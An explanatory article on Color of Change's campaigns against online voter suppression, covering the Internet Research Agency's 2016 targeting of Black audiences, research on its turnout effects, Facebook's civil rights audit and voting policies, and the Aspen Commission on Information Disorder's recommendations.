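# Color of Change on online voter suppression, disinformation and AI-generated election content

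## How were Black voters targeted online in 2016, and did it lower their turnout?

Color of Change is a US racial justice organisation that campaigns mainly online. James Rucker and Van Jones founded it in 2005, after Hurricane Katrina, to strengthen the political voice of Black Americans. They borrowed their method from MoveOn.org, a progressive group that organised its supporters through a large email list. A typical campaign begins with a petition, then puts pressure on a company that has money or reputation to lose. In 2009 Color of Change urged advertisers to abandon Glenn Beck's Fox News programme after Beck called President Obama a racist. From 2011 it pressed corporations to stop funding the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group that supported laws requiring voters to show identification. It also has an affiliated political action committee, the type of legal entity American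 groups use to spend money on elections. Rashad Robinson ran the organisation from 2011 until December 2024, and under him it demanded in 2017 that Facebook disclose the Russian material from the 2016 election.

Voter suppression is any effort to stop or discourage eligible people from voting, whether by law, intimidation, deception or persuasion to stay home. It predates the internet, and flyers with false polling dates have been used for decades. Digital voter suppression works through online posts, advertisements or messages, which often only chosen groups see. Unlike a flyer on a lamp post, a Facebook advertisement is shown to the people its buyer selected, so their neighbours and election officials may never learn of it.

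Arguments about online election content often confuse four things. False voting instructions give people the wrong date, place or method, for example by telling them they can vote by text message. Intimidation makes people afraid of what will happen if they turn up to vote. Some appeals discourage voting on the grounds that it is pointless or that no candidate has earned people's votes. Fabricated campaign material, such as an invented scandal or a faked recording, is meant to influence whom people vote for, not whether they vote. It is disinformation (false or misleading content spread on purpose) but not voter suppression.

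Appeals not to vote are harder for platforms to moderate than false voting information. A platform can delete a wrong election date without taking a political side. It can't do the same with the complaint that neither candidate cares about Black people, because the complaint contains no checkable falsehood and some real activists sincerely make it. The deception in 2016 was about who was making the appeal.

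### How the Internet Research Agency worked

Those people worked for the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a company in St Petersburg, Russia, that ran fake American accounts and bought advertisements around the 2016 election. Facebook, Twitter and Google's parent company, Alphabet, gave data on the accounts to the Senate Intelligence Committee, which asked two outside teams to analyse it. Both teams reported in December 2018. DiResta, Shaffer and colleagues wrote *The Tactics & Tropes of the Internet Research Agency* for the cybersecurity firm New Knowledge, and Howard, Ganesh and colleagues wrote *The IRA, Social Media and Political Polarization in the United States, 2012-2018* for Oxford University and the network analysis firm Graphika. The committee published its own findings on social media in 2019, in the second volume of *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016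 U.S. Election*.

DiResta and colleagues describe an office that operated like a marketing agency. It opened in mid-2013, trained more than a thousand people to post round the clock, and targeted Russian and Ukrainian audiences before turning to Americans.

Its staff began by inventing online communities. Of the 81 Facebook pages in the data, 30 were aimed at Black audiences and had about 1.2 million followers in total. Another 25 were aimed at the political right (1.4 million followers) and seven at the left (about 690,000). On the pages for Black audiences, which had names such as Blacktivist and Black Matters, the staff posed as Black activists.

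For most of the operation, these pages hardly mentioned voting. They praised Black beauty and Black-owned businesses, retold Black history and, above all, covered police violence. Of the 1,107 videos the IRA put on YouTube, 1,063 were about Black Lives Matter and police brutality. The pages promoted one another and mixed in articles from genuine Black media, so a person who followed one soon saw content from dozens more. DiResta and colleagues call this a "media mirage" and found nothing comparable among the Facebook pages aimed at the right or the left. The Senate Intelligence Committee counted 11.2 million engagements (likes, shares, comments and other reactions) for Blacktivist alone.

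The people behind Black Matters disguised it well. It started as a Facebook page in June 2015 and grew into a website and a podcast, advertising jobs for American writers and calling for photographers and lawyers to come to its events. DiResta and colleagues found that several accounts with large followings, including Color of Change, shared its articles on their own Facebook pages. They do not suggest that Color of Change's staff knew where the articles came from. Journalists did not voice suspicions about the page until October 2017.

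The IRA began urging this audience not to vote, or to vote for a third party, only in the last days before the election. On 6 November an Instagram account called woke_blacks congratulated followers who meant to sit the election out and suggested the Green Party's Jill Stein to the rest. The next day another account, afrokingdom_, told Black people not to vote, in a post that drew 453 engagements. DiResta and colleagues also found false voting instructions. A Twitter account posing as a liberal gay man urged Clinton supporters to skip the queue and vote online, with little uptake. They list three kinds of suppression message, which are false instructions, stay-home messages and appeals to back a third-party candidate, and do not include intimidation. In the same week, pages aimed at right-wing audiences filled with stories of rigged machines and illegal voters, apparently to make people angry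 enough to turn out.

The IRA bought advertisements for the same purpose. One, which purported to come from an African American group, read in part "No one represents Black people. Don't go to vote." *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (Kim, Dahlke and colleagues, 2026) reports that the IRA targeted it using Facebook's ready-made interest categories, including "Martin Luther King, Jr." and "Malcolm X". This is microtargeting, the use of personal data to show an advertisement only to a narrowly chosen group.

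Advertising was nevertheless a small part of the IRA's work. The IRA spent about $100,000 on Facebook advertisements over two years, while its operations cost about $1.25 million a month. The Senate Intelligence Committee compared its roughly 3,400 advertisements with its more than 61,500 Facebook posts, 116,000 Instagram posts and 10.4 million tweets, and concluded that paid advertisements were not key to the IRA's activity. The committee also found that IRA operatives targeted no group of Americans more than African Americans. Over 66 per cent of the Facebook advertisements contained a term related to race.

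Audience response differed by platform. For Twitter, *Black trolls matter* (Freelon, Bossetta and colleagues, 2022) sorted 5.2 million original tweets from Russia's Internet Research Agency (IRA) by the identity each account had assumed. Earlier researchers had grouped accounts posing as Black activists with the rest of the left. When three coders separated them, the Black-presenting accounts made up 107 of the 218 left-wing accounts and drew most of that group's engagement. About 75 per cent of their tweets received at least one like, against roughly a third or less for the other categories. The IRA did not manufacture this response itself, since its own accounts supplied under 1 per cent of the retweets and replies. Accounts posing as conservatives still collected slightly more engagement in total, because they tweeted almost three times as much.

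The IRA's appeals to Black audiences appear to have been less successful on Facebook. Despite all the effort put into pages for those audiences, they made up only two of the ten IRA pages with the most engagement. On Twitter, Freelon and colleagues note that they could count likes and retweets but could not see who gave them. The tweets they studied also date from 2009 to 2018, so much of the engagement has nothing to do with the election.

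### Did people stay home?

These counts cannot show whether the targeting kept anyone from voting. DiResta and colleagues wrote that the platforms had supplied too little information for a strong assessment of the effect on the election. The best attempt to measure that effect used data that didn't have to be requested from a platform.

Young Mie Kim, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, began collecting data on online ads before the 2016 vote. A survey firm recruited a sample that resembled the voting-age population, and participants installed a browser tool that worked like an ad blocker but copied ads instead of hiding them. The tool ran for six weeks, from 28 September to election day, and 10,441 of its users also completed a survey about themselves. A second firm later searched for these people in the states' voter files by name, birthdate and address, so the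 researchers did not have to rely on what people said about their own voting. The files can confirm that a person voted, but a missing record may mean either that the person stayed home or that the match failed, so the team had to fill those gaps with a statistical model.

Kim and colleagues then searched the captured Facebook advertisements for language typical of known Russian ones and identified 59,771 as voter suppression. Their broad definition covers boycott appeals and deception, but also promotion of third-party candidates and attacks on a candidate from the voter's own side. An advertisement for Jill Stein asks people to vote, so a good part of this material may not be suppression in the ordinary sense. Boycott appeals were the most common type, according to Barncard's article for the university, *Research shows social media advertising suppresses voting in targeted communities*.

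The evidence is strongest on targeting. Nonwhite people in battleground-state counties where minorities make up more than half of the voting-age population received the most suppression ads, even after the team controlled for income, education and party. Barncard reports that they saw nearly ten times as many of these ads as white people in white-majority counties elsewhere did.

The researchers estimated the effect on turnout by comparing people who saw such an advertisement with similar people who did not. They first paired individuals who were identical on 35 characteristics, including race, income, education, party, candidate preference and voting history. Turnout was 5.7 percentage points lower among the exposed, but this method discards everyone without an exact match and often leaves too few people for a firm estimate. Their main method, entropy balancing, keeps everyone and weights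 the unexposed people so that, as a group, they have the same mix of the 35 characteristics as the exposed group. After weighting, 65.89 per cent of the exposed group voted, compared with 67.75 per cent of the unexposed group. The 1.86-point gap is statistically significant, but Kim and colleagues stress that it is small.

The paper translates this effect into 4.7 million lost votes, a figure that deserves little weight. It is about 1.9 per cent of 250 million, roughly the number of adults in the country, so it includes people who never saw one of the advertisements. If a third of adults saw one, the figure would fall by two-thirds. The paper also compares it with a popular-vote margin of 4.9 million, but Clinton's actual lead was about 2.9 million.

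The largest gap in the study needs care as well, because two versions of it circulate. Among nonwhite people in minority counties of battleground states, turnout was 17.3 percentage points lower for those who saw the advertisements than for those who did not. The figure of 14.2, which appears in the media brief from Kim and colleagues, compares the same exposed people with unexposed white people in white-majority counties of other states. It therefore mixes the advertisements with race and geography, and 17.3 is the number that bears on what the advertisements did. (The paper prints both with a per cent sign, but both appear to be percentage points.)

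Neither number is precise. If they come from the same model, they imply that unexposed nonwhite people in the targeted places voted at a rate about three points above unexposed white people elsewhere. That would be odd, because nonwhite turnout nationally was about 12 points below white turnout that year, by the census figure that Kim and colleagues cite. The comparison group may have been unusual.

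A deeper problem is that the advertisements were not randomly assigned. The advertiser chose who saw them, using information that the researchers lacked. Kim and colleagues correctly argue that exposure cannot reflect users' own selection, because Facebook users do not choose their advertisements, but the advertiser's selection can still bias the comparison. Suppose two Black women in Milwaukee have the same age, income, party and voting record, but one spent the summer reading about police killings and losing patience with both candidates. An advertiser using Facebook's interest categories is more likely to reach her, and she was also more likely to stay home with or without the advertisement. Matching on 35 characteristics treats the two women as interchangeable. The team's test on 2012 turnout gave little sign of a spurious effect, which is evidence against long-standing differences between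 the groups, but it cannot rule out a disaffection that was new in 2016.

The researchers also compared exposed people only with those who had seen other political advertisements. Turnout was still lower among exposed people, but the difference was not statistically significant. They also found no significant difference between exposed people and those who had seen no political advertisements. The smaller groups may partly explain the lack of significant results. But people who saw ordinary political advertisements voted at higher rates in the same data, so part of the 1.86-point difference may reflect campaigns raising turnout among other people rather than boycott messages discouraging voters.

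The estimate also does not measure Russian influence, because the IRA was only one of the sponsors. None of them had filed reports with the Federal Election Commission. Barncard says only that the IRA bought many of the advertisements.

### Why a study of Twitter found nothing

*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023), published three years earlier by a different team, surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times during the 2016 campaign and linked their answers to the posts in their feeds. People with more IRA posts in their feeds did not change their views, or their vote, more than others did. The estimated change in support for Trump was a fall of 0.18 percentage points, with a 90 per cent interval from a fall of 1.15 to a rise of 0.78. A broader measure, which also counted Clinton supporters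 who moved to a third party or did not vote, gave a similar result.

Part of the reason is who saw the posts. One per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure, and strong Republicans saw about nine times as many IRA posts as Democrats or independents. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed had about four IRA posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

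The Twitter finding does not contradict the Wisconsin result. Eady and colleagues used surveys about attitudes and votes to study unpaid tweets from the IRA, while Kim and colleagues used turnout records to study paid Facebook advertisements from many undisclosed sponsors. Most important, the Twitter estimate rests mainly on strong Republicans, so it is weak evidence about messages written to discourage Black Democrats. Eady and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship might look different if other people had seen the posts, and that their findings do not extend to other platforms. An average effect close to zero is also compatible with a real effect in a small group.

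Eady and colleagues cite earlier research in which Facebook advertisements or campaign videos moved vote choice by about 0.7 of a percentage point. Turnout is a different outcome, and readers may have been unusually receptive to boycott messages, but a 17-point effect would still be extraordinary. A small reduction in turnout among the people the advertisers targeted seems plausible, but the subgroup figure is probably a large overestimate.

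Black turnout fell in 2016, for the first time in 20 years in a presidential election. The Star Tribune's *Russian 2016 influence operation targeted black voters* reported the decline alongside the New Knowledge findings and added that no one could determine whether the Russian campaign had caused it. Barack Obama, the first Black president, was on the ballot in 2008 and 2012 but not in 2016, so turnout would probably have fallen somewhat regardless of what appeared on Facebook. The same difficulty applies to Color of Change's 2024 statement about why the 2016 election went as it did. To separate the effect of the Russian campaign from that of Obama's absence, researchers would need to know which Black voters saw the messages and how the same people had voted before. Kim and colleagues come closest to this, but they report their results for nonwhite people as a whole.

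## What did Color of Change demand of Facebook and other platforms, and what did it get?

Color of Change had been in dispute with Facebook over harassment and policing for two years before it raised the Russian advertisements. In 2015 it persuaded the company to take down pages that published the home addresses and workplaces of Black activists. In August 2016 it protested after Facebook took Korryn Gaines's account offline at the request of Baltimore County police, during a standoff in which officers killed Gaines, a 23-year-old Black woman.

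### The Russian advertisements and the audit

On 30 October 2017 Color of Change and 18 other groups wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, and Sheryl Sandberg, its chief operating officer (Muslim Advocates 2017). They asked Facebook to publicly disclose every advertisement, page, event, account and post it had traced to Russian operatives targeting Black, LGBTQ and Muslim communities, and to notify the people and organisations those operatives had impersonated. They also asked for an independent, public audit of how Facebook's policies affected civil rights.

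The groups knew only the examples that had leaked to the press. Four weeks earlier, Facebook had given Congress nearly 3,000 advertisements (Huddleston, 2017, *Russian Facebook Ads Targeted Muslims, Gun Owners, Black Lives Matter*). The public saw them in May 2018, when Democrats on the House Intelligence Committee released about 3,500 (Romm, 2018, *"Pro-Beyoncé" vs. "Anti-Beyoncé"*). So Congress, rather than Facebook, met this part of the demand. The release left out the IRA's ordinary posts, which far outnumbered its advertisements. In December 2018 Robinson was still calling for "a full accounting of how race was weaponized" (Fortune, 2018, *NAACP Joins Growing List of Civil Rights Groups Criticizing Facebook*). Facebook replied that it had given lawmakers thousands of advertisements.

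The audit took longer to win, and Color of Change has given two dates for its first request. A June 2019 release dates the first demand to 2016, while a later timeline from Color of Change (2020) dates it to meetings with Facebook in 2017. Robinson, in *Facebook Town Hall Speech*, places it in the aftermath of Gaines's death, which could mean either year. The safest date is October 2017, because a letter from that month contains the demand.

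Facebook met the groups that November but did not agree to an audit. On 3 April 2018, Color of Change and Muslim Advocates began a public campaign for one. In the announcement, Muslim Advocates (2018) complained that Facebook responded to Congress and European regulators but not to civil rights groups. Facebook was under heavy pressure over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users, and Senator Cory Booker questioned Zuckerberg about discrimination at a hearing that month. Facebook agreed to the audit on 2 May. It also announced a review of alleged bias against conservatives at the same time, according to Axios' *Facebook commits to civil rights audit, political bias review* (2018).

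Laura Murphy, a former head of the American Civil Liberties Union's Washington office, led the audit with Megan Cacace of the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax. Murphy and Cacace (2020) recall in their final report, *Facebook's Civil Rights Audit*, that at first Facebook had not committed to publishing anything and its top management was not actively involved.

### The Definers affair

That changed after the New York Times reported on 14 November 2018 that Facebook had hired Definers, a public relations firm with Republican ties, which had tried to discredit Color of Change by linking it to George Soros. Soros, a Jewish financier, was one of the group's many funders and is a frequent target of antisemitic conspiracy theories. Robinson said that the group's network was then attacked and its staff received death threats, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Color of Change's Bitter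 Feud With Facebook* (2019).

Robinson responded with four demands, set out in Color of Change's *Facebook Must Answer For Dangerous Embrace of Anti-Semitism* (2018). He wanted Facebook to dismiss Joel Kaplan, its head of public policy, along with the firms involved, and to hand over the research those firms had compiled. He also wanted it to release its data on attempts at voter suppression and publish the audit. Sandberg apologised and met Robinson on 29 November. Facebook promised to publish the audit, but Kaplan kept his job.

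The first audit report appeared on 18 December 2018, and Color of Change complained that it contained no timeline or benchmarks. Still, the promise to publish was probably the most useful thing the group obtained from Facebook, because outsiders would otherwise know much less about how the company applied its voting rules. Color of Change claims the credit. Murphy and Cacace partly support this, writing that pressure from advocates led to publication and to the involvement of senior executives, but they credit civil rights groups in general and some members of Congress.

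### What Facebook banned

Since 2016, Facebook had removed posts that gave false dates, times, places or qualifications for voting, as well as offers to buy or sell votes. Shortly before the 2018 midterm elections, it extended the ban to false claims about how to vote, such as that people could vote using an app, and about whether a vote would be counted. Leinwand (2018), a policy manager at the company, gave the example of a claim that people who had voted in the primary could not have their general election votes counted. The new rule covered the kind of false instructions the IRA had posted on Twitter in 2016.

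Claims about conditions at polling places were harder for Facebook to handle. A post saying that a flood had closed a school's polling station might be true, and Facebook could not check every such report, so it sent them to outside fact-checkers. Sandberg (2018), in *Update about Facebook civil rights audit*, listed closures, long lines and waiting times among these claims. If the fact-checkers rated a post false, Facebook showed it to fewer people and put related articles beside it, but left it up. This is a weak remedy on election day, when a false report of a closure needs to last only a few hours. In June 2020 Facebook promised to check these claims with state election authorities, including in the final 72 hours, and to remove those they confirmed as false. Murphy and Cacace welcomed the change but noted that some state officials had taken part in suppression, and recommended using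 nonpartisan election monitors as well.

Facebook also expanded its rules on intimidation. By the end of 2018 it prohibited threats of violence related to voting. A year later it also banned claims that voting could lead to arrest or deportation, and in June 2020 it clarified that this ban covered claims that immigration agents would be at polling places.

Facebook banned appeals not to vote, but only in paid advertisements. The rule covered advertisements that called voting useless or advised people to stay home, and it applied to candidates too (Fortune 2019). (Murphy and Cacace date the rule to September 2019, but Facebook's *Elections Investments and Improvements* (2020) gives June.) The IRA's advertisement telling Black people not to vote would have broken the rule, but judging by the voting rules Facebook (2020) listed for that year's election, the same words in an ordinary post would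 not have.

For ordinary posts, Facebook relied on finding fake accounts. Zuckerberg argued in 2019 that much of the Russian material would have been acceptable if Americans had posted it. That distinction was reasonable, but it protects voters only if Facebook catches the impostors. Murphy and Cacace describe one case in early 2020 when it did, removing 49 Facebook accounts, 69 pages and 85 Instagram accounts that people in Ghana and Nigeria were running on behalf of individuals in Russia. The accounts had been posting about Black history, fashion and celebrity gossip, much as the IRA had done before it turned to the election.

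Facebook told the auditors that between March and May 2020 it had removed more than 100,000 pieces of content in the US under its voter interference rules, and had found virtually all of them before anyone reported them. This did not reassure the auditors, because the share of removals found by software does not show how much the software missed. They also found that when users reported a post as voter interference, Facebook usually did not send it to a human reviewer. It looked only for posts that many people had reported. Facebook explained that most such reports in 2018 had concerned political opinions that broke no rule, and that reading them all would slow its reviewers down. But users could appeal only decisions made by a reviewer, so someone who reported a false voting instruction could not challenge Facebook's failure to remove it.

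### Should politicians follow the same rules?

In September 2019 Nick Clegg, Facebook's head of global affairs, set out two exemptions for politicians in *Facebook, Elections and Political Speech* (Clegg, 2019). He confirmed that Facebook did not send politicians' posts or advertisements to fact-checkers. If a politician shared a link or video that fact-checkers had already debunked, Facebook would still reduce its reach and refuse it in an advertisement. Facebook would also presume that politicians' posts were newsworthy and generally leave them up even if they broke the content rules, unless the risk of harm outweighed the public interest. The newsworthiness exemption did not cover advertisements.

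Clegg made the announcement just before a public meeting on civil rights that Color of Change had organised with Facebook in Atlanta. Robinson told Mother Jones that Facebook had given the group no warning (*Civil Rights Groups See Profound Danger in Facebook's "Politicians Can Lie" Policy*, 2019). Robinson's opening speech on 26 September was nonetheless conciliatory, and in it Robinson thanked Sandberg as an important partner. Robinson described racism as a system of power that technology companies could not "just hack", said permanent safeguards were needed across the whole company, and did not mention voting.

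A week later, Color of Change (2019) published a statement in which Robinson objected that Facebook would now allow false claims in political advertisements even when fact-checkers had found them inaccurate. Robinson said nobody from Facebook had been willing to debate the matter in Atlanta, and called for a ban on all misinformation in political advertisements.

Zuckerberg answered the critics in a speech at Georgetown University on 17 October, which the company published as *Mark Zuckerberg Stands for Voice and Free Expression* (2019). He began by arguing that people are tempted to restrict speech in tense times, and that the restrictions often hurt the minority views they are supposed to protect. His examples were the jailing of Martin Luther King Jr. in Birmingham, efforts to shut down campus protests against the Vietnam War, and the imprisonment of the socialist leader Eugene Debs for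 an anti-war speech.

From this Zuckerberg concluded that "people should decide what is credible, not tech companies", and that voters should be able to see for themselves what politicians say. He added that other large platforms and most media ran the same advertisements. He also saw a precedent in *New York Times v. Sullivan*, the Supreme Court case behind today's broad protection for criticism of public officials. An Alabama police commissioner had sued the newspaper over an advertisement that supported King and contained false statements, and lost. Zuckerberg argued that banning political advertising altogether would favour incumbents, since challengers get less press coverage. But he said Facebook would not allow voter suppression, even from politicians, because "voting is voice".

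In a Color of Change (2019) statement the same day, Robinson replied that Zuckerberg did not understand how voter suppression and racism work in the US and was giving Trump and the right "a free pass" to spread lies. Euronews (2019) reported that Vanita Gupta, who led the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, objected to the use of civil rights heroes to defend an exemption for politicians. Murphy and Cacace later explained the history behind these replies: politicians have been among the worst perpetrators of voter suppression in the US. The exemption therefore covered the people most likely to abuse it.

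Facebook and Color of Change agreed on more than they admitted. Zuckerberg's principle relies on voters to judge politicians, and they can't do that if a lie has kept them from voting, which is a good reason to make an exception for such lies. The practical question was how broadly Facebook would interpret the exception. Robinson's wider demand, to remove every false claim from political advertisements, is harder to defend. It would have required Facebook to rule on the truth of ordinary campaign arguments about taxes or crime, and Zuckerberg's worry about the power of a private company is a serious objection to that.

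### Trump's posts about postal ballots

Facebook faced that question in May 2020, when states were expanding postal voting because of the pandemic. President Trump wrote that Nevada planned to send out "illegal" ballots and that Michigan had illegally sent ballots to 7.7 million people. Michigan was sending application forms, not ballots, and Trump later corrected that part. A third post said that California was sending ballots to anyone living in the state, when only registered voters would get one.

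Facebook's rules prohibited false statements about voting methods, but it left all three posts up. It read the first two as accusations that officials had broken the law, which its rules allowed, and the California claim as a loose reference to registered voters. Murphy, Cacace and Facebook's voting rights consultant disagreed. The auditors could not speak to the decision-makers until after the decision.

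Facebook's reading is defensible for the Michigan post, since accusing an official of exceeding her authority is ordinary political speech. It is much less convincing for the Nevada post, because a voter who believed the president might well hesitate to return a ballot that the state had lawfully sent.

Facebook left these posts up because it decided they broke no rule, not because of the newsworthiness exemption. It told the auditors that the newsworthiness policy did not cover voter interference anyway, and that in the past year it had used the policy for politicians' posts only 15 times worldwide, once in the US. The exemption from fact-checking probably mattered more, because it kept fact-checkers from rating Trump's claims and Facebook from reducing their reach.

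That March, Facebook did remove a misleading advertisement about the census from Trump's campaign. Its census rules, adopted in December 2019 after pressure from Robinson and others, explicitly covered politicians. Even so, the company took more than 24 hours to decide that the advertisement broke them, and Robinson said the damage was done by then.

In their final report, published on 8 July 2020, Murphy and Cacace concluded that Facebook's voting rules had expanded greatly since 2018 but that the decisions on Trump's posts threatened to undo the progress. They urged the company to prohibit false claims that official ballots were illegal. By the autumn Facebook had done so for advertisements, but it mostly relied on labels for ordinary posts. The labels were neutrally worded, linked to official voting information and appeared on accurate and inaccurate posts alike. The auditors had warned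 that readers would find it hard to tell accurate posts from inaccurate ones.

The audit covered only the main Facebook app in the US. It left out Instagram, where the IRA had posted more often than on Facebook.

### The boycott and the election

By then Color of Change had turned to Congress and to advertisers. In June 2020 Brandi Collins-Dexter, its senior campaign director, testified at a joint hearing of two House subcommittees on disinformation. Collins-Dexter called uncontrolled technology companies a threat to democracy and asked Congress to protect people's "data and physical bodies". Congress passed no law in response before the election. (The group's timeline files the testimony and the other events of that year under 2019.)

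The advertiser campaign, Stop Hate for Profit, asked companies to stop advertising on Facebook for the month of July. Color of Change organised it with the Anti-Defamation League, the NAACP, Free Press, Sleeping Giants and others, and more than 1,000 businesses and organisations joined. It did little visible damage to Facebook's revenue, which the company reported as about $21.5 billion for July to September, 22 per cent more than a year earlier. Facebook had millions of advertisers, so a boycott by a thousand of them could not reduce its revenue much for long.

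The effect on policy is harder to judge. On 26 June, as companies were joining the boycott, Zuckerberg announced the labels, the rule about immigration agents and a wider ban on advertisements that described ethnic or religious groups as a physical threat. But he had already promised on 5 June to review the voting rules, after members of Congress and Facebook's own employees criticized its handling of Trump's posts, and the auditors had been pressing for changes for months. The boycott may have hastened the announcement, but there is no good reason to give it sole credit. Color of Change and nine other groups dismissed the package as "nibbling at the edges" in *Facebook's Latest Policy on Hate Speech and Voter Disinformation Misses the Mark* (2020), a statement published by the NAACP.

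The organisers met Zuckerberg and Sandberg on 7 July. The next day's audit report included Facebook's promise to appoint a vice president for civil rights, though Color of Change had wanted someone in the top tier of management. Color of Change was one of eleven groups that joined a statement by the Leadership Conference, which the NAACP Legal Defense Fund published as *Facebook's Civil Rights Audit Shows Need for Reforms* (2020). The statement acknowledged progress on discriminatory advertising and the census but called for an end to "the loopholes for politicians".

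During the vote count in November, Color of Change's political action committee turned its attention to Facebook groups that were spreading false claims of fraud. Unlike the voter suppression of 2016, these claims were meant to stop officials from counting votes already cast. The PAC's *Facebook's Ongoing Failure to Moderate User Groups and Pages Poses Dangerous Threat* criticised Facebook for letting one group reach 365,000 members before removing it. By then the group had directed its members to a website where they could sign up for emails, so the organisers could reach them without Facebook.

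The committee said it had asked Facebook months earlier to stop recommending groups until officials had certified the results, and to reduce the reach of the 100 worst groups for misinformation, but that Facebook had done neither. The committee also demanded that Facebook suspend Trump's account until the count was over. Facebook did not do so until January 2021, after Trump's supporters attacked the Capitol, and it restored the account in early 2023.

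### How much of this lasted?

From 2022 the large platforms cut staff and loosened their rules. Elon Musk bought Twitter, now X, that October and dismissed about half its employees within weeks. Meta, Facebook's parent company, announced about 21,000 job cuts across the whole business over the following months. In June 2023 YouTube stopped removing false claims of widespread fraud in the 2020 election, though it kept its ban on misleading people about when, where and how to vote. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a monitoring tool it had given to voting rights groups before the 2020 election so they could find and report voter suppression posts.

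In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its US fact-checking programme and rely on notes written by users instead. *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes* (Zuckerberg, 2025) presented the policy as a return to the company's roots and cited the Georgetown speech. The announcement did not repeal the ban on false voting dates, places and methods, which Facebook's own reviewers and software had enforced. The change was more likely to weaken Facebook's response to rumours about closed polling places, because the company had originally left those to fact-checkers and had made its promise to consult state officials with the 2020 election in view.

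## What did the Aspen Commission on Information Disorder propose, and what came of it?

In January 2021 the Aspen Institute, a policy organisation based in Washington, set up a Commission on Information Disorder. The institute uses the term for the spread of false and misleading information and the harm it does. Robinson co-chaired the commission with Katie Couric, a television journalist, and Chris Krebs, the first director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that helps states protect their election systems.

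The Commission worked for six months from April, meeting by video every two weeks and once in person in Aspen, Colorado. Craig Newmark, the founder of Craigslist, paid for it through his foundation. The sixteen members included Prince Harry, the former Republican congressman Will Hurd and Jameel Jaffer, who ran a free speech institute at Columbia University. Staff from Facebook, Twitter and Google served as unpaid technical advisers, alongside Renée DiResta, whose team had analysed the IRA's posts for the Senate. Brandi Collins-Dexter, who had testified to Congress for Color of Change the year before, was one of 25 experts who recorded briefings.

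The co-chairs wrote the Aspen Institute's *Commission on Information Disorder Final Report* (2021), published on 15 November. Other members drafted the recommendations in working groups but did not have to endorse all of them. As a co-chair, Robinson shares responsibility for the whole text, though it credits no particular recommendation to him. In the launch announcement, the Aspen Institute's *Commission on Information Disorder Makes Recommendations* (2021), he said that "bad actors freely target people of color" with harmful falsehoods, and named voter suppression as one of the subjects. Stelter's *Information disorder 'creates a chain reaction of harm'* reports that he had told CNN the day before that government and business leaders needed to deal with the problem.

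### The diagnosis

The co-chairs argued that false information is a symptom of racism, income inequality and corruption, which people who spread falsehoods exploit. The IRA's pages fit this account, since they exploited real anger about police violence. A false story often works by giving readers permission to believe what they were already inclined to believe. The co-chairs did not think anyone could eliminate such stories, or should try to in a free society. They wanted to limit the worst harms, especially to the most vulnerable groups.

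Under the heading "Who is most harmed?", the commission writes that lies about a pandemic or an election can hurt everyone but hurt some communities more. A campaign may target the people who receive a message, the people it denigrates, or both. The commission lists Black Americans among the subjects of such falsehoods and describes older people as more susceptible to believing them. Elsewhere it writes that disinformation inflames long-standing inequalities, "particularly" for Black communities, and can undermine elections. The support for this is fairly thin. The commission's source for the claim about communities of colour is an article on mistrust during the COVID-19 pandemic, and it gives no estimate of votes lost.

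They also addressed who decides what is false. They argued that a free society has no "arbiters of truth", but that some subjects have reliable methods for settling facts, such as scientific testing in medicine and certification in elections. They said nonpartisan professional bodies should apply these methods under public oversight. The co-chairs accepted that any such effort risked silencing honest dissent, so they concentrated on a few subjects where experts can check claims.

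That standard is sensible for a false polling date or an invented vote count, but it does not help with the IRA's advertisement claiming that no one represents Black people, because no professional body can settle whether that claim is true.

### Fifteen recommendations

| Aim | What the Commission recommended |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Access to platform data for researchers; disclosure of widely seen posts; disclosure of moderation policies and decisions; advertising transparency |
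| Trust | Community efforts to confront historical falsehoods about race and other divisions; online forums designed to bridge divides; more diverse technology and news companies; investment in local news; social and professional consequences for people who knowingly mislead the public; election information security |
| Less harm | A federal strategy; a public fund for education, research and local institutions; better tools and teaching for users; accountability for "superspreaders"; two limits on Section 230 |

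Six of these bear directly on voter suppression, and the IRA's boycott advertisement is a good test of them.

The advertising proposal would have helped the most. Platforms would have had to report every advertisement and paid post in a standard format, including its text and images, how often people saw it and how the buyer had targeted it. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, would have kept these reports in a public archive. Journalists could then have spotted the advertisement and seen whom it targeted without waiting for Congress to release the Russian material. The archive alone would not have exposed the IRA, because the buyers used invented American identities. It would also have had to publish reports within hours to be much use in the last days before the election.

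The co-chairs proposed that Congress protect academics and journalists who break a platform's terms of service to collect public data, provided they respect users' privacy and serve the public interest. Facebook had prompted this proposal by disabling the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertisements. In 2018, it had refused a request, supported by more than 200 researchers, to protect such work voluntarily. The co-chairs also proposed that Congress require platforms to share some private data with qualified academics. This could have given the Wisconsin team the targeting information its turnout study lacked.

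The rule on widely seen posts would not have applied to the advertisement, because it covers only posts that platforms distribute without payment. It might have covered the same words in an unpaid post. The co-chairs allowed for a threshold based on reach within a particular group, so a post could qualify by reaching many Black users even if few other people saw it. But posts with little reach, such as the afrokingdom_ appeal on the eve of the 2016 election, would still fall outside the rule.

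For election information security, the co-chairs mostly wanted steady funding for state and local officials, public education about how elections work, paper records of votes, and audits before results become final. They also wanted a federal team to spot false stories early, help local officials answer them, and pay particular attention to underserved communities. Their model was Rumor Control, a website that CISA created in 2020 while Krebs was its director. Officials can correct a false election date this way, but they can do much less about a call to boycott the election unless someone has discovered that a foreign company is behind it.

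"Superspreaders" are influential accounts that repeatedly spread harmful misinformation. The co-chairs asked platforms to hold them to a higher standard than ordinary users, with penalties that rise from warnings to permanent suspension. Moderators might also review a repeat offender's new posts before anyone else saw them. Blacktivist was influential, but it mostly posted about real events, so a system that counts false statements would have had trouble with it. The recommendation fits Trump's posts about postal ballots better, since it applies regardless of a person's "role in society".

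The last proposals concerned Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online services from most liability for what their users post. The first of these would have ended this protection for paid advertisements and promoted posts, making a platform as liable for them as a newspaper would be. The co-chairs gave voter suppression by political campaigns as one reason. But even without immunity for the platform, a plaintiff would have to show that the advertisement broke some law. Urging people not to vote is normally lawful, so a newspaper that printed the IRA's advertisement would have faced little legal risk from its content.

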